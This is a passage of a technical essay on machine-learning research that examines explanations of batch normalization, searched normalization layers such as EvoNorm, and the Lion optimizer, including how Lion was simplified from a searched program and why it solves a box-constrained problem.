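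Their own explanation concerns residual networks before training. Each block adds the output of a residual branch to its input, $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(x_\ell)$. Without normalization, the branch's output has the same variance as its input, so the variance doubles at every block. With a normalization layer on the branch, its output has a variance of about 1. The signal's variance then grows only in proportion to $\ell$, and the branch contributes $1/(\ell+1)$ of the variance of the block's output, which is 1 per cent in the 99th block. Deep blocks therefore initially pass on their input almost unchanged, which keeps the gradients stable.

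If this is what makes deep networks trainable, multiplying each branch by a small number, about $1/\sqrt d$ or less for $d$ blocks, should also work. De and Smith removed normalization and gave each branch a learned multiplier, a method they called SkipInit. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
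| Multiplier starts at $1/\sqrt d$ | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0 | did not train | did not train |
| Whole block divided by $\sqrt 2$ | 92.4 | 88.9 | did not train |

The last row tests the rival explanation that normalization only has to stop the signal from exploding. Dividing the whole block by $\sqrt 2$ keeps the variance constant but leaves the branch as strong as the shortcut, and very deep networks still failed.

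The successes were less surprising because in *Fixup Initialization*, Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019) had already trained residual networks of 10,000 layers without normalization by rescaling the initial weights. De and Smith explained why such rescaling works and showed that one number per block is enough.

De and Smith's explanation accounts for how batch normalization helps train deep networks, but not for its other effects. On ImageNet with batches of 256, SkipInit reached 74.9 per cent accuracy and batch normalization 75.0. With batches of 4,096, SkipInit fell to 70.8 while batch normalization stayed at 74.9. De and Smith accepted that larger stable learning rates help with large batches, so part of the earlier account still held. They also found that noise from the choice of batch reduces overfitting.

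### Networks without normalization

Brock, De and Smith (2021), in *Characterizing signal propagation to close the performance gap in unnormalized ResNets*, used this explanation to design networks. They scaled the branches by fixed numbers and found another problem when they plotted the signal at every depth. The mean output of ReLU is about 0.40 for a standard normal input. The random weights into a unit rarely average exactly zero, so each unit's output gets an offset that is the same for every image. The offsets build up with depth until they are larger than the differences between images.

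Batch normalization subtracts the offset. The researchers removed it by constraining the weights instead:

$$\hat W_{ij} = \gamma\,\frac{W_{ij} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i\sqrt N},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $N$ weights into unit $i$. For ReLU, $\gamma \approx 1.71$ keeps the variance at 1. With extra regularization, a 288-layer network of this kind reached 79.5 per cent on ImageNet, the same as with batch normalization. In a short training run with batches of only four images, a 50-layer version reached 69.9 per cent and its normalized counterpart 55.7.

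The recipe did worse on EfficientNet, a family of networks based on an automated search. The smallest one lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy without normalization. Two searched methods for distorting training images also made the new networks unstable, and adding a single batch normalization layer fixed this. Brock and colleagues suspected that those searches had come to depend on normalization because they had used normalized networks.

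Networks without normalization remained hard to train with large batches. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) addressed this by limiting each unit's gradient to a small fraction of the size of its weights. Their NFNet-F1 matched EfficientNet-B7's 84.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet and trained 8.7 times as fast. Their largest model reached 86.5 per cent, a record for training without extra data.

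They also put batch normalization back into the same networks. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and the time for one training step on Google's TPU chips.

| Network | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Step without (ms) | Step with (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 73 | 112 |
| F1 | 84.7 | 84.4 | 159 | 258 |
| F2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 296 | 396 |
| F3 | 85.7 | 85.5 | 532 | 618 |

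Even with batch normalization, F1 would train more than five times as fast as EfficientNet-B7, which takes 1,397 milliseconds per step, so most of the speed-up came from the rest of the design. The limit on gradients also did not follow from De and Smith's explanation. But their account of the residual branch led to networks that work without batch normalization and lose no accuracy. No explanation of Swish or of a searched cell had made it possible to remove the component it explained without losing accuracy.

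### A searched replacement

A year earlier, *Evolving Normalization-Activation Layers* (Liu, Brock and colleagues, 2020) had used automated search to look for a replacement. Liu had also led the work on DARTS. The search treated normalization and the activation function as a single layer, built from up to ten basic operations such as addition, division, the sigmoid, and means or standard deviations over parts of the data.

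Good layers are rare in this space. The researchers tried 5,000 random ones, and none beat batch normalization followed by ReLU. Most did no better than guessing. The evolutionary search discarded any layer that had less than 20 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 steps, or whose gradients exploded when the program moved the weights in a direction chosen to be harmful. It trained the remaining layers briefly in three small networks, because a layer that worked in one often failed in another. Each search ran on 5,000 processors for two days. The researchers then compared the ten best layers on ImageNet.

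They ran one search without restrictions and one that excluded statistics over the batch. The best-known results are EvoNorm-B0 and EvoNorm-S0:

$$\text{B0: } \gamma\,\frac{x}{\max(s_{\text{batch}},\; vx + s_{\text{image}})} + \beta, \qquad \text{S0: } \gamma\,\frac{x\,\sigma(vx)}{s_{\text{group}}} + \beta.$$

Here $s_{\text{batch}}$ is a channel's standard deviation over the batch, $s_{\text{image}}$ is its standard deviation within one image, and $s_{\text{group}}$ is the standard deviation over a group of channels in one image. The network learns $v$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

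| Layer | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, improved training | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization and ReLU | 76.3 | 77.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| Batch normalization and Swish | 76.6 | 78.2 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| EvoNorm-B0 | 76.6 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 76.8 |

B0 clearly beat the standard layer, but its lead over batch normalization with Swish was at most half a point. It did better at locating and outlining objects in photographs, scoring 44.0 for locating them, against 43.1 with Swish and 42.1 with ReLU. Unlike the searched cells, it also beat random search with similar compute. The best layer from random search, a simplified version of batch normalization and ReLU, reached 75.8 per cent on ResNet-50.

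### Swish again

The numerator of S0 is Swish with a learned β. The 2017 search could use the product of a sigmoid and another signal as a ready-made function, but the second search had to build it from a sigmoid and a multiplication. Eight of the second search's ten best candidates contained Swish, though these eight had only three distinct formulas among them. This is good evidence that such searches tend to select Swish, but weaker evidence that Swish has an advantage, since both searches used small networks on CIFAR-10.

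Liu and colleagues then combined Swish with group normalization, the hand-designed layer that S0 most resembles. With four images per processor, the combination reached 76.5 per cent on ResNet-50, the same as S0, while group normalization with ReLU reached 75.8. S0 still beat the combination on MobileNetV2, by 74.0 per cent to 73.1.

Their brief explanation was that scale invariance might help optimization. Multiplying the input of B0 by a positive number leaves its output unchanged, and the same is nearly true of S0 for large inputs. But batch normalization and the best layer from random search are also scale invariant, so this property cannot explain why B0 does better than either.

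They also removed parts of B0, and training collapsed each time. They took this as a sign that the formula is locally optimal, but most of the failures follow from the algebra. Without $s_{\text{batch}}$, the denominator is zero at $x = -s_{\text{image}}/v$. Changing the maximum to a sum only moves that zero to a different $x$. Without the second term, the layer only divides by the batch's standard deviation, so the network has no activation function.

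With both standard deviations and $v$ set to 1, B0 outputs $x$ for negative inputs and $x/(1+x)$ for positive ones, which levels off at 1. Reversing the signs of the surrounding weights gives a curve much like ELU. The curve has no bump, although B0 performs about as well as Swish. None of this explains B0's small advantage.

In *Beyond BatchNorm*, Lubana, Dick and Tanaka (2021) extended the theory of batch normalization to other layers. They found, for instance, that normalizing over larger groups of channels makes the signals for different images more alike, which slows training. Their proof that normalization keeps the signal from exploding in residual networks does not cover the EvoNorms, though the EvoNorms also kept it from exploding in experiments.

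### Why one layer attracted more explanations

Researchers proposed at least four explanations of batch normalization in five years, but hardly any of the layers found by search. Batch normalization was in almost every image network and caused trouble with small batches and across different machines, and anyone who wanted to remove it had to know what it did. There is not much reason to find out why B0 works, because someone who doesn't want it can use batch normalization with Swish and lose very little. The difficulty of the formulas probably doesn't explain the difference, since B0 fits on one line.

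More recently, people have done some of the explaining before the search. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) reported that normalization layers in Transformers act on their inputs much like an S-shaped curve, and replaced them with $\gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) first examined which properties of such curves affect training and then searched for a better one. The result, $\text{erf}(\alpha x + s)$, outperformed both tanh and the usual normalization layers in tasks from image recognition to DNA modelling. The paper attributes the gain to better generalization rather than a closer fit to the training data, but this doesn't explain why the function generalizes better.

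## How Lion was found and simplified (2023)

Automated search can also find rules for training a network. The best-known result is Lion, an optimizer that a team at Google published in 2023. The team simplified the winning program before explaining it, so an explanation of Lion may not apply to the original program.

### PowerSign and AddSign

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bello, Zoph and colleagues used a controller like the one in the Swish search to write update formulas. The controller built them from parts that included the gradient $g$, a running average $m$ of recent gradients, the signs of both, and complete hand-designed optimizers. The proxy task was to train a two-layer image network on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data.

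Many of the proposed formulas contained sign(g)·sign(m), which is 1 if a weight's gradient points the same way as its running average and −1 if it points the other way. Two published rules use this product to rescale the gradient:

$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\, g, \qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1 + \text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\, g.$$

PowerSign multiplies the gradient by 2.72 when the signs agree and by 0.37 when they don't. AddSign doubles it or drops it.

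Bello and colleagues called the rules fairly intuitive and pointed to this signal of agreement. That describes what the rules do, but the paper's list of other discovered formulas suggests that the signal was not needed. On a Wide ResNet, PowerSign reached 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.8 for plain gradient descent. Two formulas that never compare signs scored slightly higher. One, which adds the gradient to a running average with 30 per cent of its entries set to zero, reached 92.9, and the other reached 93.0.

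The advantage was also unreliable. When a standard schedule lowered the learning rate during training, both rules only matched plain gradient descent on the Wide ResNet. PowerSign gained 0.4 points on ImageNet and 0.5 BLEU in translation, but both rules did worse than Adam at predicting English text.

### Momentum, AdamW and signSGD

Gradients from small batches are noisy, so most optimizers follow a running average of them, known as momentum:

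$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta) g_t.$$

A gradient's weight in the average is multiplied by β at every step, so the average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ steps. That is 10 steps for β = 0.9 and 100 for β = 0.99.

Adam also keeps a running average $v$ of the squared gradients and divides $m$ by its square root, which evens out the step sizes of different weights. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, added decoupled weight decay to get AdamW, usually written as

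$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left(\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\theta_t\right),$$

where ε is a tiny constant and λ sets the strength of the decay. If one puts the decay into the gradient instead, Adam divides it by $\sqrt{v}$ as well, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. By 2023 AdamW was the standard optimizer for Transformers. It has to store two extra numbers, $m$ and $v$, for every weight.

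Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, studied a simpler rule that moves each weight by $-\eta\,\text{sign}(g)$, so that machines training a network together could exchange only one bit per weight. A variant called Signum uses the sign of $m$ instead. They also noted that Adam becomes signSGD if its two averages keep no memory of past gradients, because $g/\sqrt{g^2}$ is the sign of $g$.

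### The search

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for short programs instead of single formulas. Each candidate takes the weights, the gradient, the current value of the learning-rate schedule and two stored arrays, and returns an update and new contents for the arrays. Each line applies one of 45 mathematical functions (the appendix lists 43) to existing values. The search could also change how the running averages work, which Bello and colleagues had fixed in advance.

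The search starts from a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW. It repeatedly picks two candidates at random, copies the better one and inserts, deletes or alters one line in the copy. The new candidate replaces the oldest. The search allows lines that do nothing, because a useful change can take several steps and the early ones may have no effect by themselves. Towards the end of a search, about 70 per cent of lines had no effect, and 89 per cent of candidates did the same calculation as an earlier one. Software detected both without running the code, so only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 candidates needed training runs.

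Each proxy task trained a small Transformer on images or text for less than 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. The image task used a tenth of ImageNet at low resolution. Five searches and another round that started from the best result used about 3,000 TPU v2 days in total.

Random search had nearly matched guided search for cells, but it failed for optimizers. Chen and colleagues tested more than two million random programs on a proxy task that took little compute, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. This comparison is uneven because random search had to build an optimizer from nothing, while evolution started with a good one. In a more informative control, the researchers ran an evolutionary search that could change only AdamW's constants. Even with four times the compute, it did worse than a search that could rewrite the code. So on the proxy task, at least, the gain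 did not come from better settings alone.

Candidates that did well on the proxy task could still fail on the final tasks, which could be more than 10,000 times larger. Candidates often kept improving on the proxy while getting worse elsewhere. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising ones on a task ten times larger, then on one a hundred times larger, and kept only those that beat the baseline each time. As with Swish, people made the final choice and considered more than accuracy, picking Lion for its simplicity and low memory use as well as its scores.

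### From 21 lines to six

The winning program had 21 lines. Software removed nine lines that had no effect on the outputs, and people reduced the remaining twelve to six. The table compares the twelve-line version with Lion. The function interp(x, y, a) returns $(1-a)x + ay$. The discovered program stores its running average in $v$ and a temporary value in $m$, whereas Lion stores them in $m$ and $c$, respectively.

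| Discovered program | Lion as published | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| clip $g$ to the schedule value | – | removed after experiments |
| replace $g$ by arcsin($g$) | – | removed after experiments |
| $m$ = interp($g$, $v$, 0.899) | $c$ = interp($g$, $m$, 0.9) | rounded |
| update = $m/\sqrt{m \cdot m}$ | update = sign($c$) | merged three lines |
| $v$ = interp($g$, $m$, 1.109) | $m$ = interp($g$, $m$, 0.99) | merged two averages and rounded |
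| add 0.4602 × weight | add λ × weight | turned into a setting |
| multiply by 0.0002 × schedule value | multiply by the learning rate | turned into a setting |
| store cosh(update) in $m$ | – | removed because nothing reads it |

The automatic clean-up kept the line that sets $m$ to a hyperbolic cosine because $m$ is one of the program's outputs. Removing the line changes nothing, since the next training step overwrites $m$ before using it.

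The discovered program computes the sign of $m$ by dividing $m$ by the square root of $m^2$, although a sign function was available. AdamW divides $m$ by the square root of an average of squares, so the sign probably arose when a mutation replaced that average. If so, Lion's most distinctive feature was a small change from the starting program. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports another evolutionary search that arrived at sign updates, though its optimizer also keeps Adam's adaptive terms.

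Chen and colleagues removed the clipping and the arcsine because they saw no loss of quality without them, though algebra does not justify either removal. Clipping shortens the gradient of the whole network if its length exceeds the schedule value. The sign ignores overall length, but clipping can still change the update because it changes how much each gradient contributes to the running average. If two successive gradients have lengths 1 and 5, the second normally counts five times as much in the average, but with clipping at 1 they count equally. The arcsine matters less because it barely changes small numbers (the arcsine of 0.1 is 0.1002).

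### A shorter memory

The two averaging steps combine exactly. The first gives

$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v.$$

The constant in the second step is greater than 1, so that step goes past $m$ and most of the way back to the old average:

$$v_{\text{new}} = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m = 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v.$$

Constants $a$ and $b$ are equivalent to a single average with decay $ab$. Here $ab = 0.996991$, which gives a memory of $1/(1 - 0.996991)$, or about 330 steps.

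Chen and colleagues describe the constants as roughly 0.9 and 1.1 and the combined decay as roughly 0.99. The product of 0.9 and 1.1 is 0.99, but when $ab$ is close to 1, a small rounding error changes the memory a lot. The twelve-line version had already lost some of that memory. The original 21 lines contain 0.89999998 and 1.109133, whose product is 0.9982.

The last column of the next table shows the ratio of the current gradient's weight in the update to the previous gradient's weight. For Lion, with constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, this ratio is $(1-\beta_1)/(\beta_1(1-\beta_2))$.

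| Version | $\beta_1$ | $\beta_2$ | Memory (steps) | Current gradient relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program, 21 lines | 0.900 | 0.9982 | 560 | 62 |
| After automatic clean-up, 12 lines | 0.899 | 0.9970 | 330 | 37 |
| Lion, default | 0.9 | 0.99 | 100 | 11 |
| Lion, language experiments | 0.95 | 0.98 | 50 | 2.6 |

Lion keeps the structure of the discovered program but shortens its gradient history. Chen and colleagues say that Lion balances a history about ten times as long as usual against extra weight on the current gradient. In the discovered program, the history was more than fifty times as long as usual and the extra weight was much larger. They did not report comparing the original constants with Lion's 0.99. In a test in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024), 0.99 worked better than 0.9999 for a small language model, but 0.9999 means a memory of 10,000 steps,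 far longer than in any version discussed here.

Explaining why the search selected this program therefore has to account for clipping and a memory of 560 steps, but Lion's results came from the simplified version, so explaining them does not require either.

### Where Lion did better, and where it did not

In its general form Lion is

$$c_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\big(\text{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\big), \qquad m_t = \beta_2 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t.$$

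Lion stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. Chen and colleagues needed at least 16 TPU v4 chips to train one image model with AdamW, but only 8 with Lion. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate at each step, so it usually needs a learning rate three to ten times lower than AdamW's and a correspondingly larger weight decay coefficient λ.

A large model trained with Lion to match images to text classified ImageNet photographs with 88.3 per cent accuracy without having trained on ImageNet's labels. The same model reached 85.7 per cent with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, and the previous record was 86.3 per cent. Lion also trained an image generator to AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. On two collections of text, medium-sized language models trained with Lion reached AdamW's perplexity 1.5 and 1.6 times as fast.

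Other results were weaker. On ResNet-50, Lion reached 76.45 per cent accuracy, AdamW 76.34 and gradient descent with momentum 76.22. Lion brought no clear improvement to the main part of a system that generates images from text. Most importantly for current practice, Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity throughout training on Google's largest text dataset, with models of up to 7.5 billion parameters. The models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on language tasks. The largest, for instance, averaged 61.7 on 21 tests of language understanding, against 61.3 with Adafactor. Chen and colleagues considered perplexity arguably the more reliable measure.

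"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" also compared Lion with PowerSign and AddSign, two rules found by an earlier search. On ViT-B/16, a Transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches, Lion reached 80.8 per cent accuracy, AdamW 80.1, PowerSign 79.0 and AddSign 78.5. The earlier search had used a small convolutional network as its proxy, and its rules did not carry over to this newer kind of model.

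### The sign as a source of noise

Chen and colleagues attributed Lion's success to the sign operation, which they said "adds noise to the updates" and so acts as regularization, keeping the network from fitting its training examples too closely. This advantage explanation implies that Lion should fit the training data less well than AdamW but do better on new data, and that its lead should shrink when something else already prevents overfitting.

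When ViT-B/16 was trained with Lion, its loss on the training photographs was 0.75, compared with 0.61 with AdamW, yet its accuracy on new photographs was almost two points higher. Adding random noise to the finished weights raised the training loss to 3.74 for AdamW but only to 1.37 for Lion, which suggests that Lion had found a flatter part of the loss surface. Stronger weight decay does not explain the difference, because the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient λ was nearly the same for both optimizers (0.0010 and 0.0009).

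The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent. Strong augmentation means distorting and blending the training photographs, which is itself a powerful form of regularization. ViT-S/16 is a smaller version of the same model. ImageNet-21K is about ten times as large as ImageNet, and JFT-300M is larger still.

| Model | Training | AdamW | Lion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet | 76.12 | 76.70 | 0.58 |
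| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet, strong augmentation | 78.89 | 79.46 | 0.57 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 75.48 | 77.44 | 1.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, strong augmentation | 80.12 | 80.77 | 0.65 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 84.12 | 84.45 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/16 | JFT-300M, then ImageNet | 84.24 | 84.72 | 0.48 |

The results for ViT-B/16 fit the explanation well. Augmentation cuts Lion's gain by two thirds, and so does more training data. Without augmentation, AdamW does worse on the larger model than on the smaller one, a typical sign of overfitting, while Lion does better on the larger one. But the gain on ViT-S/16 is the same with and without augmentation, even though augmentation raised AdamW's accuracy on that model by 2.8 points, so that model was overfitting too. Something other than regularization probably accounts for the gain of about half a point that remains in most rows.

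A stronger objection is that the sign operation alone cannot explain Lion's lead. To test whether Lion needs two constants, Chen and colleagues tried taking the sign of a single running average, which is the Signum rule. With strong augmentation, ViT-B/16 reached 79.5 per cent for β = 0.9 and 79.9 for β = 0.99, both below AdamW's 80.1. On ViT-S/16, the two versions were about 0.7 points below AdamW. Both versions apply the same sign operation as Lion, so the way Lion combines a long memory with extra weight on the current gradient must matter too. Testing the single average without augmentation would be more decisive, because the supposed regularization would help most there.

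Regularization explains Lion's results on language models less well. It usually improves performance on new data rather than the speed of learning, and Lion's main gain on language models was speed. Regularization could still account for some of that gain, since Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on held-out text, and their largest model overfitted one of the two collections so badly that they left out that result. Regularization is also consistent with the tie on Google's largest dataset, because those models trained on 300 billion of 1.6 trillion available tokens (pieces of words) and so had little chance to overfit. But the tie fits equally well with the researchers' other suggestion, that optimizers differ less when the data are plentiful and of high quality.

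The sign may not even add noise. In 2018 Bernstein and colleagues got the opposite result, with Signum about two points less accurate than well-tuned gradient descent on ImageNet. They guessed that the sign might be suppressing noise that helps a network generalize, and suggested adding random noise to the update.

Taking the sign of an update can either amplify noise or reduce it. Suppose a weight has a true gradient of 0.01, measured with random errors of about 0.1. The measured sign is right only 54 per cent of the time, but a sign update moves this weight as far as one whose gradient is clearly 1. Gradient descent would move it about a tenth as far, so here the sign amplifies noise. If the errors are about 100, gradient descent takes huge random steps, while the sign update takes small ones. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives a convergence proof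 for Lion under noise with such extreme values. Which effect is larger depends on the gradients. Neither team measured this, and each chose the explanation that matched its own accuracy results.

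## Lion as a method for constrained optimization (2023–2026)

The noise explanation of Lion left open the more basic question of which mathematical problem the optimizer solves. Gradient descent with weight decay minimizes the loss plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, because subtracting $\eta\lambda\theta$ from the weights at each step has the same effect as adding that penalty to the loss. Lion replaces the gradient with signs, which ignore its size, so its weight decay does not correspond to this penalty or to any obvious alternative.

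Eight months after Lion appeared, four researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed that it minimizes the loss subject to the constraint that every weight stays between −1/λ and 1/λ. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) published the result in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts*. (The first author is not the Chen who led the Google team.) They had not expected this result. Liu recalls in a set of slides, *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, that they initially "did not believe it was a right algorithm" and tried hard to find more principled variants.

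### A limit on every weight

The limit itself takes three lines of algebra. Lion changes a weight θ to $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta - \eta s$, where $s$ is a sign and so is never larger than 1 in size. If $\eta\lambda$ is less than 1,

$$\begin{aligned}
|\theta_{\text{new}}| &\le (1-\eta\lambda)|\theta| + \eta, \\
|\theta_{\text{new}}| - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} &\le (1-\eta\lambda)|\theta| + \eta - \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \\
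&= (1-\eta\lambda)\big(|\theta| - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

A weight inside the limit therefore stays inside. If a weight starts outside, its excess shrinks by at least the fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step. The allowed region is a square for two weights and a higher-dimensional box for more.

For the image model ViT-B/16, Chen and colleagues at Google used a weight decay of λ = 10 and a peak learning rate of 0.0001. With this λ, the constraint is that each weight lies between −0.1 and 0.1. At the peak learning rate, the amount by which a weight exceeds that range halves at least once every 700 steps or so.

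The algebra depends only on the size of $s$, so it also covers the program that the search originally found, which included clipping and an arcsine that people later removed. That program had a fixed decay coefficient of 0.4602, so its weights could not settle beyond ±2.17. An optimizer that chose its signs at random would obey the same limit without learning anything, so Chen, Liu and colleagues also had to show that Lion minimizes the loss inside the box.

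### Lion-K and the convex conjugate

They proved this for a whole family of optimizers, which they called Lion-K. Let $K$ be a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards like a bowl, possibly with corners. In Lion's update, replace the sign with the slope of $K$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\big(\nabla K(c) + \lambda\theta\big),$$

where $c$ is Lion's mixture of the current gradient and the running average. (This form assumes that $K$ is symmetric, as in all the examples here.) The slope of $|z|$ is the sign of $z$, so taking $K$ to be the sum of absolute values gives Lion.

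Writing $f$ for the loss, Lion-K solves

$$\min_\theta\; f(\theta) + \frac{1}{\lambda}K^*(\lambda\theta), \qquad K^*(y) = \sup_z\,\big(y \cdot z - K(z)\big).$$

$K^*$ is the convex conjugate of $K$, so $K^*(y)$ is the supremum of $yz - K(z)$ over all $z$. For a single weight with $K(z) = |z|$, $K^*(0.5) = 0$ because $0.5z - |z|$ is at most 0, with equality at $z = 0$. At $y = 1.5$, the expression equals $0.5z$ for positive $z$ and grows without limit, so $K^*(1.5)$ is infinite. The penalty is zero when $|\lambda\theta| \le 1$ and infinite otherwise, which is equivalent to the box constraint.

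With $K(z) = z^2/2$, the largest value of $yz - z^2/2$ is $y^2/2$, so the penalty is $\lambda\theta^2/2$, the usual one for gradient descent. The same formula gives a smooth penalty for ordinary momentum and a hard constraint for Lion.

### Two phases and a Lyapunov function

The main proof assumes that training takes infinitely small steps with exact gradients. In the first phase, the weights are outside the allowed region, and their distance from it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The second phase begins once they are inside.

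Even then the loss does not fall at every moment, because momentum can carry a weight past a minimum and up the other side. Chen, Liu and colleagues needed a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases along the path, like the total energy of a ball that rolls with friction. Theirs is, up to a constant factor,

$$H(\theta, m) = f(\theta) + \frac{1}{\lambda}K^*(\lambda\theta) + k\,\big(K^*(\lambda\theta) + K(m) + \lambda\,\theta \cdot m\big),$$

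where $m$ is the running average of gradients. The first term is the loss and the second is the penalty or wall. Liu compares these two to potential energy and the third to kinetic energy. The third term measures how far the momentum still has to carry the weights. For one weight inside Lion's box, it equals $k(|m| + \lambda\theta m)$. Suppose λ = 1 and $m = 2$, so that Lion is pushing the weight down towards the wall at −1. At θ = 0.5 the term is $3k$, and at the wall it is zero because the weight can go no further.

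The nonnegative constant $k$ depends on the momentum settings and is zero if Lion uses only the current gradient. In that case, the loss itself always decreases inside the box.

For Lion, the rate of change of $H$ inside the box is

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -a\sum_i\big(|c_i| + \lambda\theta_i c_i\big) - b\sum_i (c_i - m_i)\big(\text{sign}(c_i) - \text{sign}(m_i)\big),$$

with positive constants $a$ and $b$. The first sum cannot be negative because $|\lambda\theta_i|$ is at most 1. The second cannot be negative either, because a larger number never has a smaller sign. So $H$ can only fall or stay the same. The slope of any convex function has this ordering property, which is why the proof extends from Lion to the whole family. By their own account, the researchers found $H$ by working backwards from such inequalities with some guesswork.

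Lion can be expected to approach a KKT point, where each weight either has zero gradient or sits at a wall of the box and would lower the loss by moving past it. If the loss has many valleys, this point is not guaranteed to be the lowest in the box.

### The loss should rise only after a threshold

Chen, Liu and colleagues illustrated the theory with two weights and the loss

$$f(x) = (x_1 - 1.5)^2 + x_2^2.$$

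Its minimum is at (1.5, 0), where the loss is zero. The box contains that point when $1/\lambda \ge 1.5$, or $\lambda \le 2/3$. For larger λ, the best allowed point is $(1/\lambda, 0)$, and the final loss should be $(1.5 - 1/\lambda)^2$. An ordinary penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|x\|^2$ would instead move the solution to $x_1 = 3/(2+\lambda)$ and raise the loss for any $\lambda > 0$.

| λ | Lion's box | Final loss with the box | Final loss with an ordinary penalty |
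|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2/3 | ±1.5 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 1 | ±1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | ±0.67 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

In the experiment, the final loss stayed flat as λ increased, then began to rise at about 0.6, close to the exact value of 2/3. The experiment could have contradicted the box interpretation, and its result distinguishes that interpretation from the more familiar reading of weight decay.

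They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 10, and all its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps. With λ = 20, the weights soon fell within ±0.05 for two kinds of starting weights. Without weight decay, they kept spreading. These tests confirm the limit, though this was almost certain in advance because the limit follows from three lines of algebra.

A riskier prediction is that, as λ increases, the training loss of a real network should also stay flat until λ passes a threshold. On CIFAR-10, the loss began to rise at about λ = 0.56, which corresponds to limiting each weight to between −1.8 and 1.8. As also predicted, larger values of λ made the loss fall faster early in training, because they bring the weights within their limits sooner.

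The cause of this threshold is less clear than in the toy example. In a network with batch normalization, dividing all of a normalized unit's incoming weights by 100 hardly changes its output, so the unit can compute nearly the same functions in a small box as in a large one. The box could still restrict the last layer, which has no normalization after it. But weight decay also changes how large each step is relative to the weights, and this could raise the final loss even if the box had no effect.

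How much the box matters in practice depends on the settings. The next table uses the Google team's settings. A weight that starts at zero and moves in the same direction at all $T$ steps can reach a magnitude of at most $\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(1 - (1-\eta\lambda)^T\big)$. The last column shows this limit for the peak learning rate.

| Model | Peak η | λ | Box | Steps | Furthest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
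| ViT-B/16, strong augmentation | 0.0001 | 10 | ±0.1 | 94,000 | 0.1 |
| Image generator | 0.00003 | 0.1 | ±10 | about 1,000,000 | 9.5 |
| Language model, 7.5 billion parameters | 0.0001 | 0.01 | ±100 | 100,000 | 9.5 |

A weight in the image classifier can easily reach the bound set by Lion's constraint, but no weight in the language model could get even a tenth of the way there. The constraint therefore had no effect on the language model and cannot explain its slightly higher scores on language tasks.

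### Other norms

If the theory is right, changing $K$ should change the constraint in a predictable way. The table shows some of the variants Chen, Liu and colleagues tried on the two-weight example, with λ set to 1 and $e$ a small positive threshold.

| What the update does to each coordinate of $c$ | Resulting problem |
|---|---|
| takes its sign (Lion) | minimize the loss in a box |
| divides it by the length of the whole vector | minimize the loss in a ball |
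| takes its sign, but outputs zero if it is smaller than $e$ | box, plus a penalty $e\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ that favours weights of exactly zero |
| clips it to between −e and e, then divides by $e$ | box, plus the penalty $\frac{e}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ |

Every path ended at the solution the theory predicted. For example, dividing by length confined the weights to a circle. None of these problems was used in discovering Lion, so the explanation correctly predicts results in new settings.

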